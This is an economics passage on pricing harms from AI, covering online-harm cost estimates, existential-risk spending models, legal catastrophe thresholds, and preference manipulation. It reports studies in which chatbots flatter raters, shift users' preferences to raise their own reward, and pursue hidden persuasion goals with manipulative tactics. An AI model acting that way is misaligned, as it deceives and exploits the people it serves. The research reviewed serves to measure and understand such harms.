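Weighting the losses from AI misuse by income requires estimating them first. The economists who model AI and growth have not tried to do this. But the British government has priced seven kinds of online harm, and a Stanford economist has priced the risk that AI kills everyone.

### What the models of AI and the economy count

AI's nearest equivalent to DICE is *GATE* (2025), an integrated assessment model from the research institute Epoch AI. It has three modules. The first turns spending on chips and research into computing power, the second turns computing power into the share of work tasks that AI can do, and the third turns automation into output, part of which pays for more chips. In the model, an imaginary planner chooses investment to maximise the present value of consumption.

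Users can also switch on two add-ons in GATE. One accounts for uncertainty about how fast automation will proceed. The other covers only good side effects, representing companies that invest too little in AI research when others share the benefits. No module or add-on subtracts anything for fraud, abuse or deaths, so AI can be a poor investment in the model but can't cause harm.

A later model does contain a damage function. Ye, Tol and Wang (2026), in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, added an AI sector to DICE. With their numbers filled in, the share of output lost is

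D = [0.58 + 0.42 × (K₀/K)^0.1736] × (loss from warming in DICE)

where K is the stock of AI capital, such as data centres, and K₀ is its starting value. The bracket shrinks as AI spreads, because AI can improve flood warnings and other protection against the weather. If AI capital grows tenfold, the bracket falls from 1 to 0.86, and the loss at 3°C falls from 3.12% of output to 2.69%. AI also speeds up warming, through its energy use and the growth it causes. If governments do little to cut emissions, the extra warming cancels between a fifth and a quarter of AI's economic gains. Those climate costs are the only harm from AI that the model includes.

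*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) helps explain why modellers have left misuse out. It lists side effects that a tax on AI might target and says why each is hard to measure. Nobody can easily forecast which capabilities criminals will exploit, the people who lose their privacy may be hard to identify, and diffuse harms are hard to trace to a particular output or platform. Most of these problems arise before valuation, in the first three steps from a hazard to a total. British officials avoided some of them by starting from crimes, which the police and survey researchers already count.

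### From £10 billion to a year of online abuse

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 requires social media companies, search engines and pornography sites to protect their users, especially children, from illegal or harmful material. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology compared the law's costs and benefits in *The Online Safety Act* (2024), the government's official assessment. It expected the law to cost about £3 billion over ten years, and estimated the cost of seven online harms to judge whether the law was worth that much.

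For child sexual abuse involving physical contact, the calculation went as follows:

1. The government had already estimated a cost of at least £10 billion for England and Wales in the year to March 2019. This covered every victim whose abuse began or continued in that year, including the effects over the rest of their lives.
2. Abuse often lasts for years, so the same victim would appear in several annual totals. Officials therefore divided by the average length of abuse, 2.17 years, and got £4.93 billion a year at 2021/22 prices, or £5.41 billion at 2023/24 prices.
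3. Police had flagged 19% of recorded offences as having an online element, and 19% of £5.41 billion is £1.03 billion a year.
4. Over ten years, after discounting and conversion to 2019 prices, this came to £7.63 billion.

The 2.17-year average came from a survey of adults who had suffered abuse as children. Some had said only that it lasted less than a year, and officials counted each of those cases as one day. They call this assumption conservative, but it raises the annual cost because it shortens the average, which the calculation divides by. If the true average were 2.5 years, the annual cost would fall from £4.93 billion to £4.28 billion.

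The 19% is also doubtful. Officers are supposed to flag an offence if any part of it happened online, but some forget, and others do not think of a WhatsApp message as online. The department therefore thinks the true share may be higher. But the flag does not record whether the abuse would have happened without the internet, so the 19% could understate the share of offences with an online element and still overstate the share that the internet made possible. An official estimating how much abuse AI causes would face the same problem.

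The department could not price abuse that involves no physical contact. The £1.03 billion figure therefore excludes the harm done to a child by a stranger who never touches her but uses AI to turn her photograph into a sexual image.

The department acknowledges that "placing a monetary value on abuse may seem reductive" to people who have experienced it. It says it priced abuse only to put the cost to businesses in context, and that the figures do not represent the full effect on victims.

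### What the department counts for each victim

For five of the seven harms, officials multiplied the number of cases by a cost per case. The costs per case below are in different years' prices.

| Harm | Cases a year | Cost per case | Ten-year total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact child sexual abuse | Share of a national total | – | £7.6 billion |
| Modern slavery | 90 | £399,000 | £0.3 billion |
| Hate crime | 1,728 | £6,270, or £14,800 with injury | £0.1 billion |
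| Illegal drug sales | Share of a national total | – | £3.9 billion |
| Cyberstalking | 807,000 | £30,800 | £218 billion |
| Fraud | 1.6 million | £1,611 | £18.9 billion |
| Cyberbullying | 911,587 | £673 | £5.9 billion |
| All seven | | | £254 billion |

These costs cover much more than stolen money and police time. Before adjustment for inflation, a stalking case cost £29,690, made up of £21,920 for emotional harm, £6,560 for lost productivity and £1,210 for health care. Emotional harm is 74% of the cost of cyberstalking, and cyberstalking is 86% of the total for all seven harms. So about 63% of the department's total is the distress of people who were stalked online, a non-market loss that officials priced without much difficulty.

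The figure for cyberbullying shows one way to do this. Health economists measure illness in quality-adjusted life years, where one unit is a year in full health. The department assumed that a depressive episode takes away 14.5% of a child's quality of life for two months, and valued a year in full health at £71,385:

0.145 × 0.167 × £71,385 = £1,728

In a survey by an anti-bullying charity, 37% of victims said they had become depressed, so the average loss per victim is £640. Adding the cost of treatment for the minority who get it brings the figure to £673.

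This method has two advantages over asking parents what they would pay to stop the bullying. Nobody has to put a price on something unfamiliar, and a year in full health has the same value for every child, so a rich family's child does not count for more. But the £640 leaves out children who are miserable for months without becoming depressed, who make up most of the victims according to the charity's figures.

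The value assigned to a harm can depend more on its category than on its severity. Suppose a boy uses AI to make a sexual image of a 15-year-old classmate and posts it twice. The department's definition of cyberbullying includes pictures that cause shame and embarrassment, so the girl's loss would be £673. If the victim were an adult, the same two posts could count as cyberstalking, which is valued at £30,800. The adult is unlikely to suffer 46 times as much. The figures differ because officials valued cyberbullying as a chance of two months' depression but took the cyberstalking figure from research on offline stalking.

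### A result that depends on cyberstalking

The department could not say how much harm the Act would prevent, so it used break-even analysis. The Act would cover its cost if it prevented 1.3% of the priced harm, or £345 million a year. These figures imply that the seven harms cost the country about £27 billion a year. If the Act prevented 3% of that harm, its benefits would be 2.3 times its costs.

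An earlier version of the assessment had put the break-even point at 2.1%. The Regulatory Policy Committee's *The Online Safety Act 2023* (2024), an official review of the department's work, explains that the estimate of total harm had since risen from £135 billion to £254 billion, mainly because the estimated number of cyberstalking victims had increased sharply. Officials had switched from the police flag to a national crime survey. The survey counts people as victims if someone has sent them more than one obscene or threatening message, or has more than once posted personal, obscene or threatening material about them that caused fear, alarm or distress.

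This definition covers a woman whose former husband has pursued her for years, but also a man who received two threats from an angry customer. The department counts £30,800 for each of them. The survey probably identifies victims better than the police flag does, but the £30,800 figure comes from research on stalking, and many of the people the survey counts may have suffered something milder. If cyberstalking is left out, the other six harms come to about £37 billion over ten years, and the Act would have to prevent about 9% of them to break even.

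The committee judged the cost-benefit analysis satisfactory but wanted the department to explain the increase in cyberstalking. It also asked the department to strengthen its assessment of AI-generated content and rely less on acts that were already crimes.

An analyst could extend the method to AI misuse by estimating the share of frauds in which AI played a part. If that share were 5% of the 1.6 million frauds, for example, the cost at £1,611 each would be £129 million a year. But the £1,611 is an average over every kind of fraud and comes from 2015/16 data, so it is too low if cloned voices let criminals take more from each victim. The 5% could also overstate the harm AI adds, since some of the criminals would have defrauded the same people without it.

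Even with better numbers, this calculation would give only the harm that now exists, whereas the social cost of carbon measures the damage from one more tonne. The equivalent for AI would be the extra fraud from, say, another million users of a voice-cloning app. To estimate that, an analyst needs a dose-response relation, meaning how much harm rises as use rises. The department had none for the internet. It assumed that online harm would grow by 3% a year, a rate it chose after looking at measures such as hours spent online and the number of videos watched.

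### Pricing a 1% risk of death

Economists have more experience pricing deaths than any other non-market loss, and most deaths from AI misuse would raise no new problem. The department lists the cost of a homicide as £4.0 million, and that figure would also apply if the killer had used a chatbot to plan the crime. Deaths on a scale that nobody has experienced are harder to price.

*How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the roughly $10 million that US agencies use as the value of a statistical life. If AI carries a 1% risk of killing everyone, removing that risk is worth 1% of $10 million, or $100,000, to each person. That is more than the United States' annual output per person, which is about $85,000. The risk in Jones's paper includes both malicious use and an AI system that kills people of its own accord, so only part of it is misuse.

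In his model, a typical person divides income y between consumption c and spending x on reducing the risk. The person maximises

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV

Here u(c) is the welfare from consuming now, δ(x) is the chance of extinction, V is the value of the rest of life and β discounts the future. Spending lowers δ but leaves less to consume, so the best amount to spend is where the last dollar does equal good in both uses.

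In his main case, the risk is 1%, spending can remove at most half of it, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of that half. The danger comes in ten years. With those numbers, the share s of GDP that the person should spend each year until then solves

e^(6.93s) = 4.23 × (1 − s)²

The 6.93 measures how well spending works. The 4.23 is 6.93 × 0.005 × 122, where 0.005 is the avoidable part of the risk and 122 is the value of the rest of life, in years of consumption. The final term shrinks as s rises, because giving up consumption hurts more when a person has less of it. The solution for s is 15.8% of GDP. For comparison, Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the risk of death was about 0.3%.

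If the 4.23 were below 1, it would be best to spend nothing. This happens when the risk is very small or spending hardly reduces it. Jones ran 10 million simulations with different values, including risks from zero to 2%. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs.

### Whether the price holds for a catastrophe

The value of a statistical life comes from choices about small risks, such as an extra one-in-10,000 chance of dying in a year. Multiplying it by a much larger risk can give a sum that nobody could pay. Jones's own welfare function shows where the multiplication breaks down. In it, a person who consumes $56,000 a year and has to pay within the year would give up this share of consumption to remove a risk p:

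180p / (1 + 180p)

For a one-in-10,000 risk, that is about $990, close to the $1,000 from simple multiplication. For a 1% risk, it is $36,000, while simple multiplication gives $100,000. Jones's estimates of optimal spending allow for this effect, but the $100,000 figure does not.

Compensation has a stricter limit because, in this welfare function, extra consumption can never raise welfare above a ceiling. Even if the payments were spread over ten years, no sum would compensate someone for a risk of death above about 5.6%. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. If those estimates are right, the risk is close to or above the level at which willingness to accept is no longer finite.

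The economist Judith Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, agrees with Jones that society should spend much more to reduce the danger, but questions his benchmark. His method assumes that losing everyone is exactly as bad as the sum of the individual deaths. To see whether governments act on that assumption, she looked at spending on asteroid defense. By her rough estimate, the United States has spent $3 billion to halve the chance that an asteroid destroys the country within a ten-year period, a reduction of 1.2 in 100,000. With 340 million people, that prevents about 4,000 deaths on average, at about $0.75 million each. The comparable figure in Jones's model is $7.5 million.

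The difference is enough to reverse his result. With a value of life one-tenth as large, the 4.23 becomes 0.42, and the best amount to spend on AI risk in his main case is zero.

But asteroid spending is weak evidence of how much people value survival. Chevalier cites a 2023 poll in which only 9% of American adults thought NASA should not work on asteroid defence. She suggests the public may find very small probabilities hard to judge. A country that deflects an asteroid also protects people abroad who paid nothing, so each government has a reason to leave the job to others. The $0.75 million may therefore reflect these obstacles more than people's preferences. It is best to read Jones's 15.8% as the amount a government would spend if it treated extinction as consistently as road deaths. Nobody has shown that the public would agree to pay it.

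The economist Martin Weitzman raised a deeper problem in 2009, in work on climate change. Very bad outcomes can dominate the calculation if their probability falls only slowly as they get worse. Suppose a $1 billion loss has a one-in-100 chance, and each loss ten times as large is one-fifth as likely. The $1 billion loss then adds $10 million to the expected damage, the $10 billion loss $20 million, the $100 billion loss $40 million, and so on. The total is infinite unless the analyst sets a maximum loss, and the answer then depends mostly on that maximum. In Jones's main case, the maximum is the death of everyone now alive. When he also counts future people equal in number to the present population, the best share of GDP rises from 15.8% to 29.5%.

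### Fifty people or a billion dollars

Laws on advanced AI also set thresholds in both casualties and money. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to plan for "catastrophic risk", defined as the risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage (Emerging Technology Observatory, *California SB 53*, 2025). An earlier draft, which the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed, set the casualty threshold at 100 people with the same $1 billion threshold for damage.

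New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, went through the same change. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) gives the original threshold as 100 deaths or $1 billion, and Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that an amendment lowered the number of people to 50. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, set a much higher threshold of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars.

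Dividing the money by the number of people gives an implied value of life.

| Threshold | People | Money | Implied value of a life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early draft of SB 53, and the original RAISE Act | 100 | $1 billion | $10 million |
| SB 53 as passed, and the amended RAISE Act | 50 | $1 billion | $20 million |
| OpenAI, read as 2,000 people and $200 billion | 2,000 | $200 billion | $100 million |

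The $10 million matches the figure that US agencies use, but this may be a coincidence. Legislators in both states halved the number of people and kept the dollar amount the same, which raised the implied value to $20 million, but they probably had not decided that a life was worth twice as much. The laws also count serious injuries with deaths, which would make the implied value of a death higher still. Above all, the thresholds determine which dangers a developer must prepare for. They do not commit anyone to spending $20 million to save a life, and a legislator could support both thresholds without thinking the casualties and the financial loss equally bad.

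Most of the harms that British officials priced could never reach these thresholds, because both laws require the harm to come from a single incident. Fraud within the scope of the Online Safety Act costs about £2.6 billion a year, well over $1 billion, but it consists of 1.6 million separate crimes. Cyberstalking costs nearly ten times as much and would not count either. The laws also cover only certain kinds of conduct, such as expert help with biological weapons or serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) adds that SB 53 excludes harm from information that was already public. Neither law sets a threshold for the number of voters deceived or of people who become dependent on a chatbot.

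### What the priced harms have in common

Nearly all the harms with an official price have an identifiable victim, a countable event, and a cost per event that was estimated before anyone tried to price online harms. Illegal drug sales are the exception, because the department had no cost for a single sale and instead took about 2% of an estimate for the whole drug trade.

These three features are not always enough to price a harm. Terrorist attacks have victims, are easy to count and have known costs. The five attacks in Britain in 2017 had direct costs of £172 million. But the department left terrorism unpriced because it could not tell how many attacks online material causes. For controlling behaviour by a partner, it had an average cost of £42,000 for each victim of domestic abuse, but no reliable count of the people who suffer this behaviour online.

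Fake sexual images of adults should be among the easier AI harms to price. A survey could count the victims, and officials could adapt the existing cost estimate for stalking until researchers had measured the distress directly. A forged recording that a million voters half believe is much harder to price, because most of those voters will never know that it influenced them, and no existing crime has a cost estimate that officials could adapt.

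## Manipulation: a harm that changes the preferences used to price it

When economists price stolen savings, early deaths and lost species, they assume that the loss does not change the preferences used to price it. A fraud victim, for example, wants her money back as much after the crime as she wanted to keep it before. Manipulation often changes those preferences. If an AI companion makes a lonely man attached to it, he will pay more to keep it, and an economist who then asks him what he would pay may record the harm as a benefit.

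### What counts as manipulation

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's *Online Manipulation* (2019) gives the example of a car-dealership manager who wants her sales team to work later. She persuades them if she argues that late summer shifts bring in more commission, or offers overtime pay, and she coerces them if she threatens their jobs. In both cases the staff know what she is doing and decide for themselves, although coercion leaves them only one acceptable option. Manipulation interferes with how they decide, and Susser and colleagues think it does so by staying hidden.

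Deception means intentionally causing someone to hold a false belief. Susser and colleagues argue that manipulation often involves deception but doesn't require it. They describe how Uber's app told drivers who were trying to stop work that they were only $10 short of earning $330. Even if the figure was accurate, Uber could still be exploiting people's habit of chasing arbitrary targets.

Sunstein does not consider secrecy essential to manipulation. *Defining Manipulation* (2025) defines it as an influence that does not respect a person's capacity to reflect and deliberate. He gave an example in the American Academy of Sciences and Letters' *Conversation with Academy Member Cass Sunstein* (2026). He said that if people disliked his book, he would be so dispirited that, with two children and two dogs, he didn't know how he would cope. He then told the audience that he had just manipulated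 them.

The two definitions classify some cases differently. In one of the hard cases in Sunstein's *Manipulation*, a father urges his adult child to visit by saying that raising a child was not always fun and that he may not live much longer. This looks like manipulation on Sunstein's definition, but if the child sees exactly what the father is doing, the influence is not hidden. Susser and colleagues describe friends who secretly arrange for a drinker worried about gaining weight to see articles about the calories in alcohol. They call this manipulation, even though the drinker makes what he considers a better choice. On their definition, the friends would not have manipulated him if they had openly tempted him with martinis.

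An analyst has to decide whether such cases are manipulation before counting anything. The broader definition used here, influence that bypasses or exploits a person's capacity to reason, covers both the hidden articles and the open guilt trip. The choice of definition matters for AI companions, because a count of hidden influences would miss an app that openly sends "Are you leaving already?" whenever a user logs off.

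### A price that depends on when one asks

The problem for pricing can be set out as a short argument:

1. Economists read the price of a loss from the preferences of the person who suffers it.
2. That price measures the loss only if the preferences do not depend on whether the loss has happened.
3. Manipulation can change those preferences.
4. The price of manipulation therefore depends on whether economists ask before or after it.

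In a hypothetical case, Owen, who is recently divorced, has watched his sister spend every evening talking to a companion app. He would pay £200 to be sure of never becoming attached to one himself. Then his new phone comes with a free trial of one. The app messages him when he is loneliest and tells him it has missed him. Six months later, he would pay £300 to keep it.

The attachment is a loss of £200 by his earlier preferences and a gain of £300 by his later ones. In the discussion of the consumption equivalent, a change of preferences halved the price of a loss, but here it turns a loss into a gain.

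Suppose a million people are like Owen, and a rule costing £50 million would stop companies from designing apps this way. Valued by people's earlier preferences, the rule prevents £200 million of harm, for a net gain of £150 million. Valued by their later preferences, it removes £300 million of benefits, for a net loss of £350 million. If an official surveyed only current users, the app would also appear more beneficial the better its designers were at making people attached to it.

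The app's messages may not have caused all of the change in Owen's case. Both times he is paying to stay as he is, and people often prefer whatever they already have. An economist could test this by surveying people who use a companion app that never sends such messages. If they changed their minds as much as Owen did, the messages would not be the cause.

A more serious objection is that the second step is too demanding, because many good things change the people who experience them. Someone who never wanted children may become a devoted parent. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, argue that asking whether people are better off by their own judgment gives no unique answer for such life-changing experiences, because they might be happy whichever way they chose. Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, had already conceded a similar point about nudges,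 which steer people by changing how a choice is presented. He acknowledged that people sometimes approve of the result only because the nudge produced the preference they now judge it by.

The objection shows that a change in preferences is not a harm in itself. But it also supports the conclusion that the price depends on when people are asked, and shows that this applies to parenthood too. Manipulation is more troubling because the manipulator chooses which preferences to produce and usually profits from them. Sunstein warns in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* that manipulated choices may promote the manipulator's welfare instead of the chooser's.

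### Which preferences to use

The simplest remedy is to use the preferences Owen had before he tried the app, because its designers had not yet had a chance to influence them. The attachment then costs £200. But Owen may have been wrong. He had only his sister's experience to go on, and a companion might have helped him through the divorce. If only his first opinion counts, nothing he learns later can change the price. And a girl who has talked to chatbots since she was four may have no earlier preferences to use.

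An economist could instead ask what Owen would want if he knew all the relevant facts. This works well when the manipulation relies on ignorance, as when a hotel hides its fees. But Owen might know every fact about the app throughout and still change his mind about whether an evening with it is well spent. In *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* (2022), the philosopher Daniel Hausman (not the Hausman of the oil-spill dispute) raises a broader objection. Behavioural economists have found that people lack a stable ranking of their options, so correcting their mistakes may not reveal a "purified" preference underneath.

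Richard Pettigrew, another philosopher, looks for a test that does not simply accept people's later approval. He draws on his own account of big decisions, which combines the values a person holds at different times. In Owen's case, the result depends on how much weight his earlier and later preferences get. If the earlier ones get 60%, the two prices cancel, because 0.6 × £200 equals 0.4 × £300. If they get less, the attachment counts as a gain. Somebody has to choose the weights, and any weight on the later preferences favours the company that shaped them.

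More cautiously, economists can count only choices made free of manipulation. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) describe each choice by the options available and by conditions that may affect behaviour but should not affect a planner's evaluation, such as the order of a list or the moment of choosing. They count one option as unambiguously better than another only if the person never chooses the other when both are available. Before applying this rule, an analyst can discard choices that are poor evidence of what the person wants. For example, American visitors to Britain sometimes step in front of traffic because they looked only to the left, not because they wanted to be hit.

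If both of Owen's choices count, neither life is unambiguously better for him, and an analyst can report only a range from a £200 loss to a £300 gain. If the analyst discards the choice he made under the app's influence, the price is £200.

Discarding a choice is hard to justify. Bernheim and Rangel consider someone who chooses one thing in advance and another in the moment. Some people trust the calmer, earlier choice, while others say that only a person in the moment properly appreciates the reward. We cannot tell who is right from the choices alone, so Bernheim and Rangel prefer to discard a choice only when there is evidence that the person misunderstood the options. In their work on addiction, they used neuroscience evidence that cues associated with a drug distort the brain's forecasts of reward.

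That test would catch hidden hotel fees, but Owen knows that his companion is software and knows what it costs. To discard his later choice, an analyst has to show that the app manipulated him, and so has to settle the dispute over what counts as manipulation before setting a price. If he were under such influence all day, there might be no choices left to use. For extreme cases such as dementia, Bernheim and Rangel suggest using the choices of similar people whose judgement is sound.

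An economist could also ask Owen again after a month without the app, but this might not help much. In the Facebook experiment described earlier, people who had spent four weeks off the site still wanted about $86 to stay off it for another month.

The last remedy is to ignore preferences and measure how well Owen's life is going, including his health, sleep and friendships. British officials did something like this for cyberbullying. They valued the quality of life that children lose to depression, without asking what anyone would pay to avoid it. Making Owen more attached to the app would not by itself change such a measure. But someone has to decide what makes a life go well, and adults may resent having officials do it for them. If the measure is Owen's own satisfaction, the app can influence that too. Bernheim argues that measuring well-being directly raises serious conceptual difficulties.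 An objective measure would also count the articles about calories as a pure benefit, even though the friends hid what they were doing from the drinker.

### The same problem inside an AI system

Developers face this choice whenever they train an AI system to satisfy its users. In the usual mathematical model, a system in state s takes action a, moves to a new state s′ and receives a reward R(s, a, s′). Training aims to make the total reward over many steps as large as possible. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, add a variable θ for everything in the user's state of mind that affects how they judge what happens. The total over H steps becomes

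total = R_θ(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R_θ(s₁, a₁, s₂) + … + R_θ(s_H−1, a_H−1, s_H)

The system's actions can now change θ as well as s, and the total has no definite value until someone decides which θ to use at each step.

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a system can show conspiracy videos to a man called Bob. He rates being shown them at −100 before he has seen any, and at +100 once they have made him a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for choosing θ. The table applies these rules to three days of videos, assuming that a day without videos scores zero.

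| Rule | Preferences that count | Score for three days of videos | What the system does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Bob's on each day | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | Shows them |
| Final reward | Those he ends up with | 300 | Shows them |
| Initial reward | Those he started with | −300 | Nothing |
| Natural shifts | Those he would have had without the system | −300 | Nothing |
| Constrained real-time reward | His on each day, but the system may not change them | Not allowed | Nothing |
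| Myopic reward | His today, ignoring the future | −100 for the first day | Nothing |
| Privileged reward | A set the designer believes is correct | −300 or 300 | Depends on the designer |
| ParetoUD | Every set he could have, all of which must approve | Not allowed | Nothing |

An economist who surveys only attached users is in effect using final reward. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommendation systems trained over long periods to maximise clicks come closest to real-time reward. They also think that chatbot training can resemble final reward, because it usually relies on people comparing finished answers, and a chatbot can win their approval by flattering them or hiding information. Common training methods are therefore close to the two rules that turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

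The rules that leave Bob alone also have drawbacks. If he were already a conspiracy theorist when training began, the initial reward rule would keep him one, even if he later began to change his mind. The natural shifts and constrained real-time reward rules prevent the system from helping people develop better preferences than they would have reached alone. ParetoUD can require so much agreement that the system does nothing useful.

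The scores also don't show whether the influence is good or bad. They would be exactly the same if the videos were piano lessons that a boy hated on the first day and loved from then on. Carroll and colleagues say of their own example that a different story with the same mathematical structure can make the influence seem desirable.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight rules either encourage undesirable influence or are too cautious. Designers must therefore either risk doing too little or make difficult judgements about which influence is acceptable. The researchers are still cautiously optimistic, because people often help one another in acceptable ways without having solved this problem.

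When a company profits from changing its users' preferences, the earlier preferences seem the best default for official figures, because the company did not choose them. Analysts should still publish the price based on the later preferences beside the official one, and should give the earlier preferences less weight if people formed them with little idea of what they were rejecting.

### Manipulation that only takes money

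Much manipulation changes only what people believe about their options, not their preferences. The harm in these cases is much easier to price. *Manipulation* (2025) argues that some manipulators are thieves who use hidden terms or automatic enrolment to take people's money and time.

One of Sunstein's hard cases is a hotel that advertises rooms at "just $200 a night" and then adds $90 in fees. Suppose a guest pays the $290, but would have taken an equally good room next door for $250 if she had seen the full price. She has lost $40 a night, not $90, and over 10,000 similar nights guests lose $400,000. She wanted a cheap room before she booked and still wants one afterwards, so an economist can ask about her preferences at either time. If no room nearby costs less than $290, she loses no money, although the hotel has still manipulated her.

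AI can make this kind of manipulation more precise. In a presentation, the economist Daron Acemoglu (2021) gives the example of Target, a retailer that predicted which women were pregnant and sent them disguised advertisements for baby products. He adds that companies can most easily exploit customers who do not recognise their own biases, such as underestimating future costs.

Acemoglu and his co-authors model the mechanism in *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation*. A platform offers a user one product at a time, and the user slowly learns how good each product is. Some products have a "glossiness" that makes them look better than they are, and AI lets the platform identify these products. Users benefit from the AI if the glossiness wears off quickly, but are worse off if it lasts.

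Suppose, with invented numbers, that a platform sells a user one gadget a month for £15. A glossy gadget looks worth £20 but is really worth £10, so the user loses £5 on each one. A good gadget is worth £17, so the user gains £2. If the user realises what the glossy gadget is worth after one purchase and the platform then switches to good gadgets, the user ends the year £17 ahead. If the user is fooled all year, they lose £60. The calculation works because a glossy gadget is worth £10 whatever the user believes, whereas Owen's attachment has no such fixed value.

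In *Harms of AI* (2021), Acemoglu wrote that there was no conclusive evidence that the costs of AI he discussed were imminent or substantial. Large experiments have since measured how much AI can change people's beliefs.

### How much a conversation changes

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement, talked to one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations covered 707 issues and lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no such conversation.

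The average conversation moved opinion by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale. Conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. A month after people talked to GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the effect remained, so a 10-point change would shrink to about 4 points. The effect lasts long enough to matter if the conversation happens shortly before an election.

The experiments also provide something close to a dose-response relation. Hackenburg and colleagues compared persuasion strategies and found that each extra factual claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinion by 15.9 points, 6.5 more than average, and would use 22.1 claims per conversation, compared with an average of 5.6. The extra claims would account for about 5 of those 6.5 points.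 Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average.

In the most persuasive conditions, 29.7% of those claims were inaccurate, compared with 16.0% on average. That is six or seven false claims in a conversation instead of about one. But telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive, so the falsehoods may be a by-product of producing so many claims.

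A small open model can also be made highly persuasive cheaply. Hackenburg and colleagues used a second model to choose the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies, which raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, matching that of a much larger commercial model. Anyone estimating how much AI persuasion there will be can't assume that only large companies will supply it.

These experiments measured persuasion of every kind. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tried to isolate manipulation. They ran nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Some participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with Gemini 3 Pro, while a control group read cards with one-sided arguments. In one version, the model had a hidden goal and was told to use manipulative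 tactics, such as appeals to guilt or false urgency. In another, it had the same goal but was not told to manipulate, and was told not to deceive.

In the policy discussions, 30.3% of the model's replies contained manipulative tactics when it was told to use them, and 8.8% when it was not. Both versions changed more opinions than the cards did, but Akbulut and colleagues found no significant difference between the two, even though one used manipulative tactics in more than three times as many replies. People were less likely to come round to the model's view after appeals to fear or guilt, and more likely to after the model had made them doubt their surroundings or disparaged other groups. These are correlations, so the model may have appealed to guilt more often when people were resisting.

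The effects also varied by subject and country. The model was most effective on investments and least effective on supplements, where it sometimes did worse than the cards. Results from India differed from those in Britain and the United States on most measures. A dose-response relation measured in British political conversations may therefore be a poor guide to the effects of investment advice in India.

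### From a changed opinion to a harm

Multiplying these effects by the number of people who talk to AI would not measure harm, because a changed opinion can be an improvement. Akbulut and colleagues cite experiments in the United States, Canada and Poland in which AI persuaded voters by giving them relevant facts and evidence. A voter who changes her mind after hearing accurate evidence has not been harmed, even if she moves by 20 points. The calculation would also leave out failed manipulation, such as an hour of guilt trips that doesn't change a voter's opinion.

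Akbulut and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm from manipulation. Process harm always occurs, because manipulation does not respect a person's ability to decide. Outcome harm occurs only if the person changes a belief or action to their own detriment. The number of manipulative replies is a rough measure of process harm. The number of people who change their minds is only a loose proxy for outcome harm, because it includes people convinced by honest arguments. The European Union's AI Act bans manipulative techniques only when they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm, so the ban depends mainly on outcomes.

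Behaviour is a somewhat better guide. Akbulut and colleagues asked people whether they would sign a petition, or give up part of a bonus of about $3 to support a cause. In an investment task, people could put another small bonus into the strategy they had chosen. But the stakes were small because researchers can't ethically do people serious harm. A change in behaviour also isn't always harmful, since moving savings into a riskier fund may be a mistake for a pensioner but sensible for a 25-year-old. Hackenburg and colleagues also warn that few people may choose to sit through long political arguments with a chatbot outside an experiment.

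Suppose an analyst overcomes these problems. A campaign's chatbot has moved the opinions of a million voters by ten points, and four of those points remain on polling day. The analyst knows how many of these people changed their vote and what the new government did as a result. The analyst still has to value that result by the voters' preferences, which the chatbot has changed. The chatbot misled them into electing the wrong party if the analyst uses their old opinions, but saved them from a mistake if the analyst uses their new ones. This is the same problem as Owen's, except that people who never spoke to the chatbot must also live under the government it helped to elect.

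### Tastes in a warmer world

Climate economists cannot entirely avoid the problem of changing preferences, because people who grow up without coral reefs may not miss them. An economist who used those people's preferences would put a low price on the loss of the reefs, partly because the reefs were already gone.

But adaptation of this kind usually moves a price towards zero. Few people would pay to keep a reef dead, whereas Owen would pay to keep his attachment. Still, a couple who retire to a town with newly mild winters might pay to keep the cold from returning, even though the town's earlier residents would have paid to keep their snow. Climate and manipulation therefore differ only in degree.

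AI manipulation also differs from warming in intent. Carroll and colleagues measure an AI system's influence by comparing a person's preferences with those the person would have developed without it. By that measure, warming influences preferences too, since people in a cooler world would have grown up with different tastes. But those changes are a side effect of burning coal, whereas a company that sells a companion app may earn more by making users attached to it. Its designers can test thousands of messages and keep the ones that work best, so the preferences economists later record may be the ones the company was trying to produce. Economists can survey people about reefs decades before the reefs disappear, but with a new app they may have only a few months before most of the people they want to survey are already using it.

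## Loss of autonomy, and whether some losses should have no price

A person can lose autonomy even if what she wants stays the same. Suppose a city council's software matches a tenant to the wrong bank account, so it stops her housing benefit, and the council allows no appeal. She still wants to keep her home as much as before. The rent she now owes is easy to price, but it is harder to say what else she has lost, or whether money is a sensible way to measure it.

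### Three things people call autonomy

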